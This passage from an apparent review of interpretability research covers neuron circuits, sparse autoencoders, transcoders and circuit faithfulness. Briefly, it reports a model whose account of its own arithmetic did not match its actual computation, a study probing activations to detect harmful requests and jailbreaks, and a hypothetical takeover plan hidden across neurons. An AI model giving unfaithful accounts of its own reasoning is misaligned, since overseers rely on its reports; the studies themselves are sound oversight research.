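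Neurons were much less useful than attention heads for this repair. Strengthening 60 neurons did not improve GPT-2 XL's performance on prompts with three brackets, whereas strengthening five heads was enough to fix the problem. The researchers suggest that neurons are limited by their fixed rankings and may need to work together with other parts of the model.

Strengthening 20 heads did not noticeably harm general coding ability in the three larger models tested. On a standard set of programming problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, while Llama 2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. A similar method raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, so the explanation may apply beyond brackets. However, the prompts all came from simple templates. The analysis also covers only the parts of the model that affect the output directly, so it gives little information about the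 earlier neurons that count the brackets.

### Circuits made of a few hundred neurons

Many researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the problem was how earlier work measured neurons. Earlier comparisons often used the output of an MLP block, after the matrix $W_2$ had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this step and found circuits about a hundred times smaller.

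They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". They ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and evaluated the circuits on 40 new pairs. They used mean ablation to test whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary.

With the RelP method, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Neurons were therefore about as efficient as features from sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had developed as a more interpretable alternative. The 200 neurons do not perform the task by themselves, because the circuits contained only neurons and the attention heads could still carry information between words.

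Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, including the step from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing these neurons' activations.

These results show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, which makes neurons practical units for tracing circuits, but the same neurons may also be active when the model does something else.

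### Do most neurons have one meaning?

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He now thinks that researchers misread much of the evidence for this view, as he explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026 that the blog thezvi quotes at length.

A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a V shape they share. He explains many other puzzling neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses as it develops. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

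In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates count poles rather than whole neurons, so CodeLlama's bracket neuron could have one job at each pole and still contribute to two sub-tasks.

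On 10 November, Goodfire published a second paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports several tests of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. A neuron that is weak on one input may be strong on the next, so this does not mean that the model can do without 92.2% of its neurons. A small increase in average loss can also hide greater damage to a skill that ordinary text rarely requires.

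The researchers then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes", each representing a different function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers gave these descriptions to another model and tested how useful they were:

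- The model could predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- It could simulate strong activations token by token. Substituting these for the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

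The 95% comes from an easy test. Few random passages mention Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in America" would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The simulation result is better evidence because the description must predict how strongly the neuron fires, and the simulation also checks whether this affects the model.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

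The essay's 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from the 2023 exercise in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, though reports on the essay often contrast the two. Cammarata worked on the 2023 project at OpenAI. The new audit's criterion is whether a neuron has one main job, and it can treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as related uses. This is looser than requiring an explanation to capture more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. The audit also covers a different model, counts poles instead of neurons and relies on much better AI tools. The blog thezvi likewise objects to treating the two figures as a like-for-like improvement.

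A comparison on the same model is more informative. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from what counts as one meaning. Applying the 2023 criterion to the new descriptions would show how much of the improvement remains when the criterion is the same.

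Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, an IBTimes UK news report on the dispute. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not think the work significantly changes the field's overall picture. Even *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic reply in Hyperdimensional, acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows.

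Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability tools. Its own agents wrote the descriptions, so replication by other groups would be especially valuable. Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford found evidence that neurons form sparse circuits, but they did not test whether most neurons have one meaning.

### What a description leaves out

Tigges and colleagues found that Goodfire's descriptions of neurons become less precise as activations become weaker. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. A short description therefore covers what a neuron does in the roughly 6% of cases where it matters most.

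The remaining activations are individually weak, but there are many of them. In the multilingual study, disabling the neurons that Wang and colleagues labelled non-activated cut English accuracy from 53.8% to 36.6%. These neurons had activations of zero or below, so some of the negative values must have mattered. The two results come from different models and use different cut-offs, and removing activations by strength leaves the strongly negative ones in place. Still, a neuron that counts as inactive under one definition can contribute to the answer.

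Nanda also says in the Hindustan Times article that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers would have to study how the model uses the two neurons together to find this plan, because accurate descriptions of each one would not reveal it. Tigges and colleagues begin to study such combinations by tracing the connections between neurons.

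### One meaning is not one task

A neuron with a single meaning can be useful for many tasks. One that detects Colorado could help a model translate a travel guide, answer a geography question and summarise a weather report. But a neuron with two meanings might be useful for only one task. The table lists the neurons described above and an invented one.

| | Used for one task | Used for many tasks |
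|---|---|---|
| One meaning | a neuron that fires only when a sum requires carrying a digit (invented) | a neuron for Colorado |
| Two meanings | a neuron that promotes one closing bracket at one extreme and several at the other | a neuron for Colorado and, rarely, tornadoes |

The table assumes that the bracket neuron does nothing else, which Rai and colleagues did not test.

To find out what a neuron means, researchers look for the inputs that activate it and check what its output does, but to find out which tasks use it, they have to disable it and compare how much performance drops on each task. The Goodfire results mainly concern what neurons mean, so even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, a model could use most of its neurons for many tasks.

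If most neurons represent narrow concepts, the overlap between two tasks' neurons should depend partly on what the prompts are about. Translating and summarising the same article on Colorado might share more neurons than translating two unrelated articles. This could help explain why, in Li and Subramani's experiments, most neurons that mattered for one sum mattered for fewer than half of the others.

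To test whether neurons belong to particular tasks, researchers could give a model several tasks on the same texts and check whether the important neurons change with the text or with the task. Kisako and colleagues made a similar comparison with arithmetic expressions and found that the task mattered more than the symbols. However, they compared connections between components, not single neurons, which may behave differently.

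## What do sparse autoencoders and transcoders reveal about tasks?

If a model stores features as overlapping directions in its activations, as the theory of feature superposition proposes, most of these directions won't match a single neuron. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to look for them. This network learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of activations, and researchers can then check which entries matter for which task.

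### A dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. Its encoder converts an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, into a long list of feature activations $z$. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction along which the encoder measures one feature. A negative entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a threshold that keeps weak interference from switching the feature on. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant.

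Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct $x$ from hundreds of thousands of slightly active features, which would not help explain $x$.

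The three directions from the earlier example, 120° apart in a plane, can serve as a small dictionary. The encoder and decoder both use these directions, with a threshold of 0.1 for each feature and $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Features present | $x$ | $z$ | $\hat{x}$ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | (0.2, 0.35) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

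In the first row, the autoencoder finds the right feature but understates it, because the penalty would give a perfect reconstruction a higher loss, 0.20. In the second row, it again finds the right features, but the reconstruction error is 36% of the vector's squared length. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. This removes the cause of the understatement, but the same $K$ may be too small for some inputs and too large for others.

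Real dictionaries are much larger. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of spatial reasoning, expanded 3,584 dimensions into 114,688 features, of which about 220 to 300 were active at a time. Researchers label each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, as they do with neurons.

### Linking features into a circuit

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it shows more of the computation. Its features can stand in for the block's neurons because they read from and write to the residual stream in the same way.

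Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of their own MLP block and every later one. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, write the predicted output of the block in layer $\ell'$ as

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

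Here $z_\ell$ contains the features that read from layer $\ell$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}$. If the model strengthens the same property over several layers, one feature can represent all of these steps.

To link features, researchers run the model on a prompt and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is then linear, so the contribution of a source feature $s$ to the input of a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

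$$\text{contribution} = z_s\,(e_t^{\top} J\, d_s)$$

The source has activation $z_s$ and writes the vector $d_s$, while the target reads the direction $e_t$. The matrix $J$ describes how the vector changes on the way to the target, including when an attention head carries it to a later token. A source that writes to several layers has one such term for each layer.

A transcoder never predicts an MLP block's output exactly. Researchers add the difference back as an error node, so that the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks gives the same answer as the original on the prompt being studied. If a feature's input were 1.5, with 0.9 from one earlier feature, 0.4 from another and 0.2 from error nodes, researchers would know that the error nodes contributed 0.2, but not what that 0.2 represented.

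An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows that lead from the prompt's tokens through the features to the answer. A full graph is too large to read, so Harrasse and colleagues keep only the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the answer's logit. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, the graph shows what a head carries from one token to another but not why the head attends there.

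### Detecting a task and carrying it out

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to decompose the task vectors of Gemma-1 2B, a Google model with 18 layers. They trained them for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP blocks, and studied 23 tasks, most of them from Todd and colleagues' collection.

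Passing a task vector directly through the autoencoder worked badly. More than ten features became active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had less effect than the original. A task vector is an average over many prompts, whereas the autoencoder had learned from individual activations. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights $\theta$ of the features to minimise

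$$-\log P(\text{right answer}) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards a combination of features that makes the model perform the task without examples, and the second pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect.

Some of the remaining features were what the researchers call task-execution features. In ordinary text, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word. In prompts with examples, 90% of the execution features' total activation was on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer. When the researchers added single features to prompts without examples, most features helped with only one task. Tasks that involved translating into English were an exception, because they shared a general translation feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues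 conclude that a second feature must encode the language. Lasnier and colleagues similarly found separate attention heads for language and meaning.

This procedure selects features that can make the model perform a task, but it doesn't prove that the model normally uses them. The researchers therefore also searched for circuits in ordinary prompts with examples, adapting a method by Marks and colleagues (2024). They used attribution patching to estimate each feature's effect separately for arrows, answers and other kinds of token.

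The search revealed a second group, called task-detection features. The answers in the examples account for 97% of these features' total activation. One responds to names of countries and another to verbs ending in "-ing". The detection features worked best in layer 11, one layer earlier than the execution features.

Removing the direction of each task's strongest detection features substantially reduced the activation of the execution features for most tasks, which suggests that the two groups are linked. The translation tasks were closely interconnected, but the link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for putting a verb into its "-ing" form.

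These features add detail to the account of task vectors. The detection features are active on the answers and the execution features on the arrows, so attention heads must carry information from the answers to the arrows. Todd and colleagues found that the heads behind function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as heads carrying this information would have to.

The circuits are far from complete. With 500 nodes (each a feature on one kind of token), their faithfulness averaged only 0.6. The researchers also searched only from layer 10 on, because earlier layers mostly process individual tokens and estimates of a feature's effect were less reliable there.

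Within these layers, the circuits were quite specific. Removing enough of one task's circuit to reduce its faithfulness to 0.3 mainly harmed that task and closely related ones. Li and Subramani's feature circuits were also fairly specific. But two tasks could still share a lot in the first half of the model, which this comparison left intact.

### Adding 36 and 59

Detection and execution features explain how a model might select a task, but not how it works out the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out answers, using attribution graphs and a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.

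For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two parallel paths:

| Step | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Neither path determines the sum alone, because a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 105. Combining the two gives 95. The features in the middle row work like entries in a memorised addition table.

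The researchers labelled the features by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this conversation contained the same parallel paths as the graph for the sum alone, so the model's explanation did not match its computation.

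The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and similar ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation included five features also seen with the arithmetic prompts, and others for the journal's founding date.

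The researchers tested whether the model uses this feature in the citation by replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8. Like Merullo and colleagues' repair of GPT-2 Medium, this intervention is better evidence of reuse than overlap alone.

The same features can also supply an intermediate result. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and help the model reach 27. They act as a task signal that controls how the model uses its general addition features.

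These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The examples show that a model can reuse an addition feature across very different texts, but they don't show how much of its arithmetic works this way.

### One meaning in several languages

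Lindsey and colleagues also compared prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had a common structure, with features for the operation (find an antonym), the word to apply it to, and the output language. The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. However, they had to set the new features to six times their normal activation, well outside the model's usual range.

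How much the languages share depends on whether one counts active features or influential ones. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The graphs also lacked an important step, because the antonym features seemed to work partly by changing where attention heads attend.

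Harrasse and colleagues examined whether such sharing depends on English being the main training language. They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English from 20% to 90%. For each transcoder feature, they computed a multilingual score, which with normalisation is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

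where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language $l$. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one divided equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one divided equally among all five scores 1.

The score, averaged over features and weighted by how often they were active, was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again at the end. This pattern hardly depended on the share of English in the training data, and it also appeared in a model trained without any English. It did not appear in smaller models with four layers. Intervening on a small set of frequently active features in the last layers could also change the output language.

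These results support the idea that a model can use the same middle layers for a task in several languages and choose the output language separately. They are stronger evidence about representation than about computation, because the score measures only where a feature is active, not whether it affects the answer.

### Three kinds of spatial reasoning

Sharing across languages need not extend to tasks that seem related. An and colleagues tested this with three families of multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning. The first required the model to combine relations such as "D is behind C", the second to track a direction through a series of turns, and the third to calculate a position after several movements. The researchers used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with prompts in English, Chinese and Arabic.

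Only 12–18% of the features overlapped between task families, so An and colleagues conclude that the models have largely separate features for different spatial tasks rather than one general representation of space. Different languages shared some of their most frequently active features, but many fewer of the features that contributed most to the answer.

The 12–18% figure is weak evidence for separate machinery. Separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering, and An and colleagues do not explain how they matched the features. They trained the dictionaries on prompts from the tasks, using the layer where each family's spatial information was easiest to read. Each dictionary was trained on at most 420,000 tokens, compared with 150 million in the study of in-context learning. The features may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts as much as the reasoning.

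The causal tests are also hard to interpret. Removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on the questions about movements and by 29% on those about turns. But the Qwen models answered only 23–28% of the questions about turns correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so they had little ability to lose. The patching experiments on movements are more convincing, because inserting activations from a prompt with a different route shifted the answers towards the end of that route.

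### What the dictionaries miss and distort

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct most of an activation and still lose the information needed for a task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in 2025 while trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They tested how well both generalised to new data and to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

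The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new material. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new material. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder must have discarded relevant information.

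Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on 113 tasks, including some with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. An accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that a lower reconstruction error may not make a dictionary more useful. Peng and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than autoencoder features at making a model talk about a chosen concept.

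Training can also distort the features that a dictionary does contain. Smith and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The loss can encourage this. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and that every text about dogs activates both. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, add $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the vector equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$. The dictionary with the lower loss therefore has an "animal" feature that doesn't activate on dogs. Disabling that feature wouldn't affect the model's answers to questions about dogs, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that those answers don't depend on the concept of an animal.

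A larger dictionary may instead split "animal" into features for individual species. Two tasks that shared the general feature might then appear to share no features, even though the model has not changed. Smith and colleagues report that a newer design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, seems to reduce absorption considerably.

Dictionaries can also differ between training runs. Training starts from random weights, and more than one dictionary may give the accurate, sparse reconstructions that the loss rewards. Smith and colleagues point out that no one has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, and they doubt that one exists. An overlap between two tasks is therefore more credible if it appears in several dictionaries of different sizes.

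In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these features come from the model or from training the autoencoder, they removed the features' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no frequent features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new autoencoder still learned frequent ones, so the frequent features seem to reflect something in the model.

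Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so it takes two features to represent a property that varies in both directions. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model is about the next token. Even when these features are real, they can mislead a comparison of tasks. If a feature has an independent 30% chance of being active on each token, it will be active at least once in 99.9% of 20-token prompts, so any two tasks would appear to share it.

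A few of the frequent features also seemed to change meaning between texts, so a fixed label would be wrong for them. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering along such pairs pushed the model's continuation towards the topic the feature had marked in the same text. When an AI judge compared the continuations with examples from other texts, the result was unclear in 53–80% of cases, compared with 2–5% for examples from the same text.

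### The case for dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

Smith and colleagues reduced their research on sparse autoencoders after these results, though they still consider them useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the negative results concern concepts the researcher has already chosen, such as harmful intent. Researchers can train a probe to recognise such a concept from labelled examples, and the probe has access to everything in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, because it provides candidate concepts without labels. For example, researchers can use one to find concepts that might predict how many people click on a headline.

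The addition graph fits this argument. Researchers would have had to suspect that a path for the sum's rough size existed before they could look for it with a probe. Once the graph had suggested the two paths and the addition table, they could test parts of the explanation on the original model.

However, dictionaries are not always necessary even for discovery. Smith and colleagues used theirs to notice that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. But Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets. Kharlapenko and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a 2023 study of classification from examples had already described something much like task-detection features. That study traced how information flows from the example labels to the final answer.

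## When can a circuit be trusted as an explanation?

Researchers usually look for one circuit per task by averaging each edge's score over a dataset. This procedure doesn't test whether the model uses a single mechanism for the task. It returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others, as Rai and colleagues point out in their work on data-driven circuit discovery.

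### One circuit from two tasks

To see what happens when the assumption is false, they mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list of items and their boxes, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and then has to name the item in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B and measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks.

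| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails at the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. This circuit mostly combines the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the bottom row could easily conclude that the two tasks share a mechanism.

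### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues suspected that ordinary datasets might hide the same problem. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, entity binding, addition and completion of a repeated sequence. The variants differed in complexity (three names instead of two), in syntax (asking about the eighth item in a list instead of the first) or in domain ("Person X" instead of "Mary").

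They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from a second variant that differed in the same respect. A transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise in the test prompts. The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
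|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits were much less faithful on prompts other than their own. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first of eight items had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth.

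The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are ambiguous. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but not the reverse. The longer sum may need the same steps plus a few more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task. Even for these pairs, a fixed budget of 5% could exclude edges that only one variant needs, so a failure is more convincing if it persists in larger circuits.

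Comparing the circuits' parts would have missed most of these differences in transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction.

### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

Data-driven discovery adds a clustering step before the averaging. It scores every edge on each prompt separately, keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of that prompt's total score, and clusters prompts with similar sets, without using the task labels. Researchers then find one circuit per cluster.

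In GPT-2 small, this split a mixture of indirect-object prompts and repeated sequences into seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. Each cluster's circuit worked on prompts from its own task and almost never on prompts from the other. When Rai and colleagues grouped the prompts randomly instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

The results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the clusters separated the variants. All of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. But only four of the seven pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, and random groups also did so for two. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random grouping, although the researchers had given the method the number of variants.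 They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

### Different circuits that perform alike

The opposite mistake is to see two mechanisms where there is one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target next.

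In four conditions, the researchers drew each prompt's words from a single frequency band, based on how often a word occurs in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. In a fifth, they sampled words at their natural frequencies. They found three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using new prompts each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

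The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped in the other bands, and a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for these structural differences, which make the models seem to have special mechanisms for rare words.

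Redundancy would explain how circuits with different edges can do the same job. The discovery method, ACDC, tests each edge in turn and removes it if doing so barely changes the output. If edges A and B carry the same information and ACDC tests A first, it removes A and then has to keep B. If a slight difference in the prompts makes B look less important, ACDC may keep A instead. Circuits from the same frequency band also differed from one run to the next, which is consistent with this explanation.

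A finding of no difference means little unless the tests could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected a difference. In the Pythia models, the smallest advantage the swap test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller advantages may exist. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results consistent with those from the copying task.

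The test also has to remove everything outside the circuit. If an attention head sends its output to 50 later parts and the circuit includes three of those connections, an edge-level test keeps only those three, while a source-level test keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit. The source-level test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made incomplete circuits look interchangeable with complete ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use source-level tests.

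### Why both results can be right

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth item in a list, or the odd one out among three names, may take different steps from the simpler version. The most direct comparison is Rai and colleagues' repeated-sequence task, which also requires copying. All nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

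Both groups relied on the same test, which runs each circuit by itself on the other circuit's prompts. Comparing edges can't distinguish two mechanisms from two equivalent routes through one mechanism, because the edges differ in both cases. Swapping the circuits can, provided that each circuit was found using only one kind of prompt. The circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity binding would pass on both tasks because it contains the parts for both.

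Swapping still needs a baseline. Rai and colleagues allowed for noise in the test prompts, but the repeated runs on Pythia show that circuit discovery is noisy too. Swapping two circuits found from different prompts of the *same* variant would show how much faithfulness is lost to that noise.

The choice of discovery method could also affect the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues decided against EAP-IG, the method behind the 136 comparisons, because its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy on the copying task at sizes where ACDC's recovered 79–99%. If EAP-IG misses parts of a circuit, a swap might fail because those parts are missing. EAP-IG and other attribution methods also often disagree about which parts matter. Using ACDC to repeat the seven comparisons that failed completely would show how many still fail.

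### From symbols to sentences

Heads chosen on one kind of prompt can also transfer partially to another. Li and colleagues chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using symbolic prompts full of Bs and Cs. Disabling these heads lowered the model's accuracy on written reports by 8.2 percentage points, roughly half the 15.2 points lost by disabling eight heads chosen on written reports. In a larger test with more topics, the loss was 7.4 points in the same model, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

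The choice of heads depended heavily on details of the symbolic prompts. When all the Bs came first, disabling one head removed about 91% of the symbol counts' effect on the answer. When all the Cs came first, disabling twelve heads removed about 66%. The answer words also mattered. Heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". In a scan of 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer words, 6% met the researchers' thresholds for strong reuse.

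This leaves two possible explanations for the transfer to written reports. The eight heads might weigh evidence, or they might help to write "yes" or "no", which both the symbolic prompts and the reports required. Li and colleagues say that they cannot tell which is right from their experiments. Disabling the heads on yes-or-no questions that involve no counting would help to distinguish the two.

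### Does a stable circuit mean a better model?

A circuit that changes from one version of a task to the next could be a sign that the model has not learned a general method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea without cutting the circuits off at any particular size. Each edge $e$ gets a score,

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

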